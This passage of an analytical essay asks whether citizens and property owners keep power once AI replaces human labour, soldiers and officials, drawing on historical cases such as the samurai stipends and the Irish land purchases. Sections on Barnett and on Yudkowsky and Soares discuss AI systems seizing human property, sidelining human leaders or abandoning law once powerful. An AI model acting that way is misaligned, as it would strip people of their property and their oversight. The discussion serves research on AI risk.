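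If so, governments should become more democratic when their oil production declines. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries whose production fell for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them had become more democratic. After fifteen years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to the general trend, and by about 20 points among the larger producers. Drago and Laine point out that income from AI will not run out as oil does.

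Schmoll and Swenson see substantial evidence that oil wealth helps authoritarian governments stay in power, but they write in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* that researchers still disagree about whether the resource curse exists. Smith and Waldner suggest in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that it may exist only in certain times and places, since the United States and Canada industrialised partly on resource revenues and stayed democratic.

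Established democracies seem fairly safe. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) compares each of 12 oil countries with a weighted mix of similar countries that had found no oil. Oil mostly harmed democracy in the long run, but not where democracy was already strong. The University of Sussex reports a similar pattern in a study of 1,255 political leaders. Giant oil discoveries helped leaders stay in office only where democracy was failing.

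This is good news for the countries that lead in AI and hold free elections. Norway shows that a democracy can survive a large income that its citizens didn't earn. It gets about 30% of its public revenue from oil and has saved more than $300,000 per inhabitant. But its people still do the rest of the country's work, and a government that lost their cooperation would soon lose the other 70% of its revenue. We therefore can't infer from Norway what happens to citizens whose work has no value to anyone.

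### Soldiers, revolts and the vote

Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts per inhabitant from natural resources, a little over $8,000 a year, and one autocrat ruled each country for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, it fell only from 263 to 109. *The Intelligence Curse* takes these figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think autocrats share oil money when they fear a revolt. Oman's sultan faced a serious rebellion when he came to power.

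Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain the spread of the vote in much the same way in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). Suppose the poor can threaten a revolt in only one year out of ten, and the ruling class promises each of them €10 a year to keep the peace. It will pay only in the years when they can revolt, so the promise is worth about €1 a year. If a revolt would gain them €5 a year, they revolt. The vote keeps its value even in years when the poor can't threaten a revolt, so the rulers can prevent one by extending the franchise when the poor wouldn't believe a promise of money.

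Britain's prime minister, Earl Grey, defended the 1832 Reform Act, which extended the vote, as a way to prevent a revolution. Sweden, which stayed neutral in the First World War, agreed to universal suffrage in late 1918, just after revolution broke out in Germany. In *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found that between 1820 and 1938, European countries were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events in other countries.

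Other cases fit Duvenaud's account better. Britain's electorate grew from under 8 million to more than 21 million in 1918, partly because Parliament could hardly refuse the vote to men who had come back from the trenches. *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), by Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, examines whether governments also taxed the rich more in return for military service. Across 19 countries from 1816 to 2000, top inheritance tax rates rose steeply when countries mobilised mass armies, but extending the vote had little effect on them.

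That finding should worry people who expect to rely on their votes. If voters got money from the rich mainly when the state needed voters as soldiers, they could keep the vote after automation but gain little from it. However, inheritance tax is only one policy, and voters may have cared more about schools and pensions.

The need for mass armies has already declined. Scheve, Stasavage and Massimiliano Onorato argue in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014) that railways made huge armies possible, and that precise long-range weapons later made them less useful. The United States ended conscription in 1973 and France about 25 years later, and neither took the vote away from anyone. So the vote can outlast at least one of the needs that helped create it, though both governments still relied on their citizens' work and taxes.

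A footnote in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) mentions a group who fared worse: the samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors. Conscripted peasants with rifles could beat them. Japan's new government, afraid of the Western powers, introduced conscription in 1873 and abolished the samurai's stipends in 1876. Some samurai rebelled in 1877, and the conscript army defeated them. Competition between states had pushed a government to replace the people it used to depend on, and they had no means left to resist. Many former samurai still did well as officials, because the government needed educated people. If machines could do that work too, people replaced as soldiers would have no such posts to move into.

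If governments extended the franchise because they needed people to beat their rivals, competition could lead them to take it back once they no longer needed people. If they extended it because they feared revolt, they could take it back as soon as machines could put one down, even without rivals. Carvalho thinks both kinds of dependence could end. In what he presents as an unlikely extreme, elites would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education and none to support a basic income.

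### How often competition removes a state

States fail far less often than firms. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal notes that about half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist, which works out to an average loss of a little under 0.4% a year. Suppose half of today's states support their jobless citizens and half do not. If the supportive states disappeared at 0.4% a year and the others never did, the supportive ones would take 1,150 years (4.6/0.004) to fall from half of all states to 1%.

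The state deaths that did occur had little to do with how states treated their people. Fazal found that states between two rivals were the most likely to die, as Poland did in 1939 between Germany and the Soviet Union. Violent state deaths have become rare since 1945, which she attributes largely to a norm against conquest. North Korea has survived despite being far poorer than South Korea for decades. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 showed that the norm has limits, and an AI-equipped army that could win quickly and with few losses might weaken it further.

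Governments can also copy their rivals, which is much faster. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky argues in *From Shocks to Waves* (2014) that many countries change their form of government at once when a great power suddenly rises or falls. Democracy spread after both world wars and after the Soviet collapse, while fascism spread in the 1930s, when Germany was recovering and the democracies were in a slump. If a dictatorship with an automated economy did visibly better than everyone else, other governments might copy it within ten or twenty years.

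*The Intelligence Curse* suggests that a state which taxes AI companies to pay for a basic income could fall behind other states. How far behind depends on how much the income costs as a share of output. If it costs 20% of today's output, and the cost stays fixed while output grows tenfold, its share falls to 2%. That would take about 24 years at 10% annual growth, or about nine years at 30%.

The early years still leave the supportive state behind. If output is proportional to capital and a rival that gives its citizens no support reinvests everything it produces, the formula for fixed spending gives the supportive state 80% of the rival's output in the long run. If both have to spend half their output on other things, such as weapons and replacing worn-out machines, the figure is 60%. A state can survive such a gap, as Canada has long done beside an economy more than ten times the size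 of its own.

But voters may not accept a fixed sum. Rich countries now spend about a fifth of their output on pensions, health care and other social programmes, a much larger share than when they were poorer. If a state always gives its citizens 20% of output, while a rival reinvests everything and grows at 30% a year, the supportive state grows at 24%. Its share of the two countries' combined output then falls from half to 1% in about 97 years. A compromise in which the citizens' share falls as output grows could satisfy both the citizens and the state for longer. After a hundredfold growth in output, 2% of it would pay each citizen ten times what 20% pays today.

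Duvenaud has a different reason to doubt that the cost will stay fixed. He expects people to live comfortably for a long time while the machine economy grows around them, until land or energy becomes scarce. A family's acre could then power an enormous number of machines. If the rent on that acre rises as fast as output, the share of output needed to house the family won't fall. He imagines others would come to see such families as decadent, especially if the same resources could support millions of digital minds.

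Even so, this pressure is weaker than the pressure on a dispatcher, who can slow the delivery firm on every route. A citizen who receives a pension and votes every four years doesn't slow the machines. The state could lose more from the regulations voters ask for, such as a ban on new data centres, but nobody has measured how much such regulations would reduce growth after automation.

### Soldiers and officials who refuse

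Voters also depend on workers who can refuse to cooperate with someone who seizes power. In March 1920, Wolfgang Kapp seized Berlin with the help of mutinous troops. To govern Germany, he needed thousands of people to come to work. Instead, workers went on strike, senior civil servants ignored his orders and the central bank refused him money. He gave up after four days.

Kulveit and colleagues see two checks of this kind. A government can't treat people too badly if its soldiers and police come from among them, because the soldiers and police might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and officials can also refuse particular orders. Machines could remove both checks by replacing these people.

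Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through ten officers, each with a 20% chance of refusing. All ten obey in about 11% of cases (0.8^10). If one officer gives the order to machines instead, it is carried out in 80% of cases. The calculation assumes that a refusal stops the order, which isn't always true. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and other commanders carried out the order. A refusal protects citizens only if the government can't easily replace the person who refuses, and a government with machines always can.

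Replacing workers can therefore harm citizens in a way it doesn't harm shareholders. The delivery firm's owners lose nothing when software replaces the dispatcher, but if the city replaces its police officers and clerks, its residents lose people who might have refused to enforce an illegal decree.

Competition between states pushes harder to automate some of these jobs than others. An army that needs a person to approve each shot at an incoming missile may lose the battle, so armies have a strong reason to automate air defence. Foreign rivals gain little when riot police take an hour to decide whether to clear a square. European countries spend about 1% of their output on police, so they can also afford to keep them human. A country could automate its missiles and keep human police, as long as nobody could turn the missiles' operators, or an army of robots, against its own cities.

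Governments also have domestic reasons to automate the police. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI officials, if somebody can control them, would not take bribes, build a following or defy their superiors out of conviction. Rulers who fear a coup would find this attractive even if they had no foreign enemies.

Developers could build AI systems that can refuse orders. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents, particularly those working for governments, should refuse to break the law. Such a system might refuse more reliably than a frightened conscript. But all copies of it would probably respond the same way, and whoever controls the next update could change how they all respond at once, which Kapp could not do with the civil service in 1920.

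### Rule by a few people, or by none

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson agrees that governments have less reason to look after people whose work has no economic value, and that power could pass to a small number of officials, executives and owners. He disagrees that these people would then lose power too. He thinks a few dozen people might control the leading states and AI companies, and that honest AI advisers would warn them in time. At worst, he suggests, they could wait in a bunker while their machines competed, then come out and control whatever the machines had gained.

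David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, finds it quite easy to imagine how such people could fail. They may want to cooperate and still not agree on how to divide the gains. If a pact would save two countries a total of €100 billion a year, but one demands €70 billion of it and the other €50 billion, they can't both get what they demand. Each would be better off accepting less than having no pact, but each may hope the other will give in first.

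They might also give up the distant future for gains in the present. The critic Krueger imagined a bargain of a century in power followed by an AI takeover. For someone who discounts the future at 3% a year, everything after the first hundred years makes up only about 5% of the value of a permanent income, so an offer that raised the income by 6% for a century and then ended it would be worth taking. Davidson replies that people who expect very long lives and already live extremely well should become more cautious. At a discount rate of 1%, the later years make up 37% of the value, and the offer would have to be much better.

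Davidson also objected that leaders could hand over control to AI systems that represent them, so anyone who loses out must have had unfaithful ones. Krueger replied that faithful systems may exist but perform so much worse that competitors won't use them. They disagree about boards and their AI managers in the same way, but here fewer people are involved and no government above them can enforce a deal. The smaller number helps Davidson's case because a few leaders can negotiate more easily than thousands of boards, but it also weakens his case because one reckless leader out of five does more damage than one reckless board out of thousands.

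Kulveit questions whether leaders are principals at all, because he thinks a person at the top of a large institution often serves it more than they direct it. If a government's AI systems are faithful to the state as an institution, human leaders may end up approving whatever the systems decide. If the systems are faithful to the president, the country becomes a personal dictatorship, which he thinks the state and its citizens would resist. Davidson asks why leaders wouldn't notice that the systems were sidelining them and change the systems' goals. He also asks why a system faithful to the state would neglect the state's official purpose of protecting its people.

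Even if citizens have lost their political power, it still matters whether people or machines rule them. A human ruler could keep everyone alive with a tiny share of an automated economy's output, though one participant in the discussion feared that rulers might prefer to spend it on other causes. A human ruler can also give power back. Franco chose Juan Carlos to succeed him as Spain's head of state and continue his regime, but the new king supported free elections, which Spain held within two years of Franco's death.

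## What protects property when its owners are no longer needed

Legal ownership protects people only as far as courts, police and armies will enforce it. If the delivery firm's AI manager stopped paying dividends, the forty retired owners could sue, and if it ignored the judgment, the court could send bailiffs to seize the vans. Owners who contribute no work therefore depend on judges and bailiffs, or on the machines that replace them, to enforce their claims.

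In a 2025 discussion, Kulveit thought people would have to rely more on the state once they lived on capital income. Davidson doubted this because property already depends completely on the state. Duvenaud answered that someone who loses her savings in a one-time theft can still earn a wage, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve.

### Why a dividend is easier to take than a wage

The driver who saves €4,000 a year at a return of 5% has about €50,000 after ten years. If the government then confiscates all of it, thirty more years of saving still give the driver about €266,000. A retired shareholder who lives on €40,000 a year from a fortune of €800,000 has no way to start again. Small risks also add up. At a 1% chance of confiscation each year, a family has a 39% chance of losing everything within fifty years and an 87% chance within two hundred, though families with wages can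 recover in between.

Duvenaud's answer concerns the person whose property is taken, but the position of whoever takes it changes too. If the council seized the drivers' wages, they would stop coming to work, but if it seized the forty retired owners' dividends, the vans would run as before. The council holds back mostly because it needs other people's money. Suppose the city wants to attract €100 million of new investment, and seizing the delivery firm would make investors demand an extra 2 percentage points a year in returns. The city would gain a firm worth €1 million but pay an extra €2 million every year.

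This protects the forty owners only as long as investors think they could be next. If everyone is sure that the council will take property only from idle pensioners, or if automated firms can finance themselves, the council loses very little by seizing it. Davidson is right that owners have always depended on the state, but the state has also depended on owners, or on people who would be alarmed if it robbed owners, and automation could weaken that dependence.

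Whole social classes have kept a legal claim to an income after losing their function, at least for a while. How long they kept it and how much they received when they lost it varied widely.

### How Japan ended the samurai's stipends

When Japan's civil wars ended in the early seventeenth century, the regional lords had large armies and no wars to fight. They turned their samurai into officials and went on paying them hereditary stipends, mostly in rice collected from farmers. The arrangement lasted about 250 years, so the samurai kept their stipends long after they had lost most of their military usefulness. But it was expensive, and by 1871 more than three quarters of the lords' domains had debts larger than a year's revenue, according to *Making reform and stability compatible with each other* (Yamada, 2021).

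In 1868, a group of lower-ranking samurai overthrew Japan's old regime and set up a central government in the emperor's name. Three years later, the new government abolished the domains and had to take over the stipends they had paid to samurai. These made up more than 30% of state spending and went to about 400,000 households, nearly 5% of the population. The government wanted the money for a modern army, schools and industry, and once it introduced conscription in 1873, it no longer needed a hereditary class of soldiers.

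From December 1873, samurai with stipends below 100 *koku* (18,000 litres of rice) could choose to exchange them for a grant, paid half in cash and half in government certificates, according to the National Archives of Japan's *Sample of Government Certificate for the Stipend (25 Yen)*. The government extended the offer to all samurai in 1874, according to *Samurai disestablished*, and made the exchange compulsory in 1876. By then about a third of those eligible had accepted.

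Everyone else received bonds worth a multiple of their yearly stipend, so the fraction of income a samurai kept was that multiple times the interest rate. The following examples come from the official scale for hereditary stipends, reproduced in *The Samurai Bond* (Basco and Tang, 2023).

| Yearly stipend | Value of bonds, in years of stipend | Interest rate | Yearly interest | Income kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
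| 70,000 yen | 5 | 5% | 17,500 yen | 25% |
| 6,000 yen | 7 | 5% | 2,100 yen | 35% |
| 850 yen | 8 | 6% | 408 yen | 48% |
| 120 yen | 11 | 6% | 79 yen | 66% |
| 20 yen | 14 | 7% | 19.60 yen | 98% |

On paper, the richest lost three quarters of their income and the poorest lost almost nothing. But a stipend of 20 yen had barely been enough to live on, and Yamada writes that the interest was too little for most households. The bonds also paid a fixed sum, and prices soon rose quickly. If prices rise by half, 19.60 yen buys only what 13 yen bought before. The new income wasn't hereditary either, because the government paid off all the 7% bonds by 1891 and left their holders with a lump sum.

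The compulsory bonds were worth 174 million yen. With the earlier voluntary payments, the settlement came to about 210 million yen, or nearly half of Japan's national income in 1876. That was six times the government's yearly revenue, so the government could not have paid it in cash. Basco and Tang estimate that the government's yearly payments to the samurai fell by almost two thirds, from 34.6 million yen before the revolution to 12.8 million after the conversion.

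### The revolt of 1877

Four major revolts broke out within a year. The largest began early in 1877 in Satsuma, one of the domains that had led the revolution. Its leader, Saigō Takamori, was a hero of that revolution who had left the government in 1873. More than 30,000 former samurai joined him. They had grievances besides the stipends, including the loss of their right to wear swords. They besieged the castle at Kumamoto for about fifty days, but its garrison of conscripts held out, and in September the army killed Saigō and his last few hundred followers.

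The government printed money to pay for the war. That contributed to the inflation, so the samurai who had stayed at home and accepted their bonds also bore part of the cost.

Most samurai did not revolt. Yamada argues that the government had deliberately won over the people who could have led a revolt. It let the lords keep their private fortunes, gave them pensions and made them peers. About 30% of former samurai found work with the new state, and at first they held nearly 80% of its jobs. Others became teachers or received loans to start businesses, although fewer than half of 342 state-supported ventures were clearly profitable. Those left out had few capable leaders, and their old loyalties to separate domains made it hard to coordinate.

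The bonds also gave the samurai a stake in the new order. The government let them use the bonds as capital for national banks, whose number rose from 6 to 153 in three years. In 1879, samurai and former lords supplied 76% of these banks' capital. A samurai who owned bank shares would have lost them if a rebellion had brought down the government that backed the bonds.

Competition between states played a part in this, because fear of the Western powers gave the government a reason to end the stipends. But the government also needed the power to end them. Yamada points out that other countries faced similar threats and failed to reform, and he attributes Japan's success to a revolution that had already broken the old elite's political power.

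### How Irish landlords were paid to leave

In 1870, tenants worked about 97% of Irish farms. Many landlords lived elsewhere, and tenants made most of the improvements. After bad harvests in the late 1870s, tenants organised rent strikes and boycotts, and from 1881 land courts could set rents below what a landlord asked. Landlords also lost their place in local government when elected county councils took over in 1899.

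The British government then lent tenants the money to buy out their landlords. It had begun with small schemes, and the Land Act of 1903 made the terms attractive to both sides. For example, if a farm rented for £100 a year and sold for 22 years' rent, the tenant borrowed £2,200 from the state and repaid 3.25% of that, or £71.50, each year for about 68 years, after which he owned the farm. The landlord received the £2,200 plus a 12% bonus from public funds, for a total of £2,464. Invested at 3.5%, that earned him £86 a year, and he no longer had to pay an agent or chase tenants for rent.

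So the tenant paid less and the landlord lost little. Taxpayers paid the bonus, and the tenant benefited from the British government's low borrowing rate. By 1914, most Irish tenants had bought or were buying their farms.

Irish landlords who waited to sell did worse than those who sold earlier. Between 1920 and 1923, during the wars over Irish independence, armed groups burned down more than 250 country houses. In 1923 the new Irish state forced landlords to sell most of the remaining tenanted land and paid them in bonds.

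Former landlords who had taken cash no longer depended on Irish goodwill. In 1932 the Irish government stopped passing on farmers' loan repayments to Britain. Britain responded with tariffs, and the two countries settled the dispute in 1938 for £10 million. A landlord who had invested his money in London lost nothing, because the farmers' debts were by then a matter between the two governments.

### Retired people who vote

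Retired people are the most encouraging comparison, because hundreds of millions of them keep their wealth and receive pensions without working. Americans over 70 own roughly 30% of US household wealth. About three quarters of Americans over 65 vote in presidential elections, compared with about half of those under 25.

Their state pensions have little legal protection. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the US Supreme Court held that workers who had paid into Social Security, the public pension system, did not have a property right to the benefits. Congress could therefore reduce them, but it has been very cautious about doing so. When the system ran short of money in 1983, Congress raised the retirement age only for people then 45 or younger. People already retired had to wait six months for an increase in benefits, and the better-off among them began to pay tax on part of their benefits.

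Votes have sometimes protected pensioners better than property law has protected savers. In 2010, Hungary's government told workers with private pension accounts to move them to the state or give up part of their future state pension. Nearly all of them moved their accounts, and the state took over savings worth about a tenth of the country's yearly output. Most account holders were still of working age, and people who had already retired kept their payments.

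But votes don't give a government the money to keep its promises. Greece's pensioners voted too, and from 2010 their governments cut pensions repeatedly because the state could no longer borrow from private investors and its official lenders demanded savings. A government that controls a productive automated economy would be much better able to pay, if it wanted to.

### Votes, allies and shared rules

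The samurai could not vote on their stipends, because Japan had no parliament until 1890. Irish landlords could vote, but their tenants had far more votes. In 1885 the Irish nationalists, who campaigned for the tenants, won 85 of Ireland's 103 seats in the British Parliament. Yet the landlords got much better terms than a samurai with a large stipend. Their allies in the House of Lords, which could veto any bill until 1911, helped them more than their own votes did. Many landlords or their relatives sat in the Lords, and the British landowners who sat with them had estates of their own to worry about.

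The samurai's former lords were potential allies of this kind, but the government had already made separate terms with them. Pensioners' potential allies are their children, who might have to support them if the pensions stopped.

An expensive claim gives others a reason to cancel it, but cost alone doesn't determine whether they do. The samurai's stipends took 30% of the state's spending for 5% of the people. Social Security takes about a fifth of American federal spending, and people over 65 make up about 18% of the population. Both have been among the largest items in their governments' budgets, though the samurai received a far larger share of spending relative to their share of the population.

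A bigger difference is that young Americans rely on the rule that protects pensions, since a thirty-year-old who votes to abolish them would lose her own, whereas no Japanese farmer could expect to inherit a stipend. Farmers' taxes paid for the stipends, and in 1877 the government cut the land tax from 3% to 2.5%. It had also been giving farmers deeds to their land since 1872, so it was strengthening one kind of property while it abolished another.

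If everyone in an automated economy lived on shares, its retired owners would be well protected, because anyone who weakened the protection of shares would endanger their own income. But the poorer half of American households own only about 1% of the shares, so most voters might gain from taking the rest. That would ruin the rich, but humans would still own the shares.

Today's pensioners also live among people who work. Employees and their employers pay for the pensions, police officers and judges enforce the claims, and nearly all of these people hope to retire. So their case is weak evidence about a society in which nobody works and machines also do the enforcing. Whether owners keep their property then depends on whether the machines enforce their claims. If the machines obey the people who control the state, the threat comes from those people. If the machines have goals of their own,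 owners depend on the machines having some other reason to obey the law.

### Barnett on a shared legal order

Matthew Barnett thinks AI systems could have such a reason. He points out that everyone else combined could easily rob or kill any one person, but few people live in fear of this because society maintains laws that protect individuals. AI systems under the same laws would rely on them for their own contracts and property. People could then live like retirees, by selling or renting out what they own.

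How strong would this reason be? Suppose people own a fraction *h* of all wealth and AI systems own the rest. If the AI systems seize the human part, their wealth rises from 1 − *h* to 1. But the seizure also shows that property is unsafe, and creates an extra chance *p* that the seizers later lose everything in the same way, perhaps to newer and more capable systems. Their expected wealth after the seizure is 1 − *p*, so they gain only if

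*p* < *h*

If people own 10% of all wealth, seizing it is not worthwhile for machines if doing so adds more than a 10% risk of ruin. If people own 90%, seizure is worthwhile unless ruin is almost certain. Human property is therefore most tempting early on, when people own nearly everything, but machines are also least able to take it then. If people's share has fallen to 1% by the time machines are strong enough, even a small risk to the legal order outweighs the gain. Barnett expects people's share to become very small, which would make it safer by this calculation.

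The weak point is *p*. AI systems might take human property and still respect one another's, just as Japan's government abolished stipends while it issued land deeds. Henry VIII closed England's monasteries between 1536 and 1540, and the Crown sold much of their land. When his Catholic daughter Mary restored the pope's authority in England, Parliament protected the buyers' titles. If human owners are as easy to tell from machine owners as monks were from gentlemen, *p* could be close to zero.

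Barnett's comparison with the lone individual has the same weakness. The rest of society rarely unites against one person, because everyone else is also an individual and could be next. Groups that are easy to tell apart from everyone else have fared worse. Human owners would be safer if their property were mixed with machines' property, for example if both held shares in the same companies and no court could cancel one group's shares without making the other's less secure.

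### Yudkowsky and Soares on far more capable systems

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that law would restrain an AI far more capable than humans. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers can't reliably choose the goals of the systems they train, and that a superhuman system with its own goals would not need people as workers or trading partners and would find better uses for the resources people live on. In response to the debate about inequality, Yudkowsky compared a human claim on such a system to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

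Yudkowsky argued in 2024 that people would not survive just because their share is too small to be worth taking. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, and the same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune was about $77. Arnault would never miss the $77, but he won't give it to a stranger who asks for it. Needing few resources helps people only if somebody with power wants to support them, or has to.

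One critic of Barnett asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal mechanism to keep humans out of their habitats. They could not, but unlike people today, they never owned the world's companies or ran its courts. People can bring AI systems into their legal order while those systems are still weak. The objection is that a system that accepts the law while weak may stop accepting it once it is strong.

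The disagreement depends largely on the balance of power among AI systems. Barnett's argument holds only if there are many systems and none can safely ignore the rest. A single system that could defeat all the others would risk nothing by breaking the law, so *p* would be zero for it. A group of systems that could make binding agreements among themselves would not need human courts either. Barnett can point to a long record of legal orders that protect the weak from the strong, but in all of them the strong were human too, and none was far more powerful than everyone else combined. Yudkowsky and Soares have to assume that some AI becomes that powerful and doesn't care about people.

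Competition between firms would not by itself lead to the seizure of owners' property. A seizure requires someone who can take the property and expects to get away with it, and a delivery firm doesn't put anyone in that position by being efficient while its shareholders sit idle. But competition could help put machines in that position if it pushed states to give them control of armies and police.

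Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* forecasts extreme inequality among human owners. Patel has said that the essay took no position on whether human property rights would survive, so its forecast applies only to a world in which those rights are still enforced.
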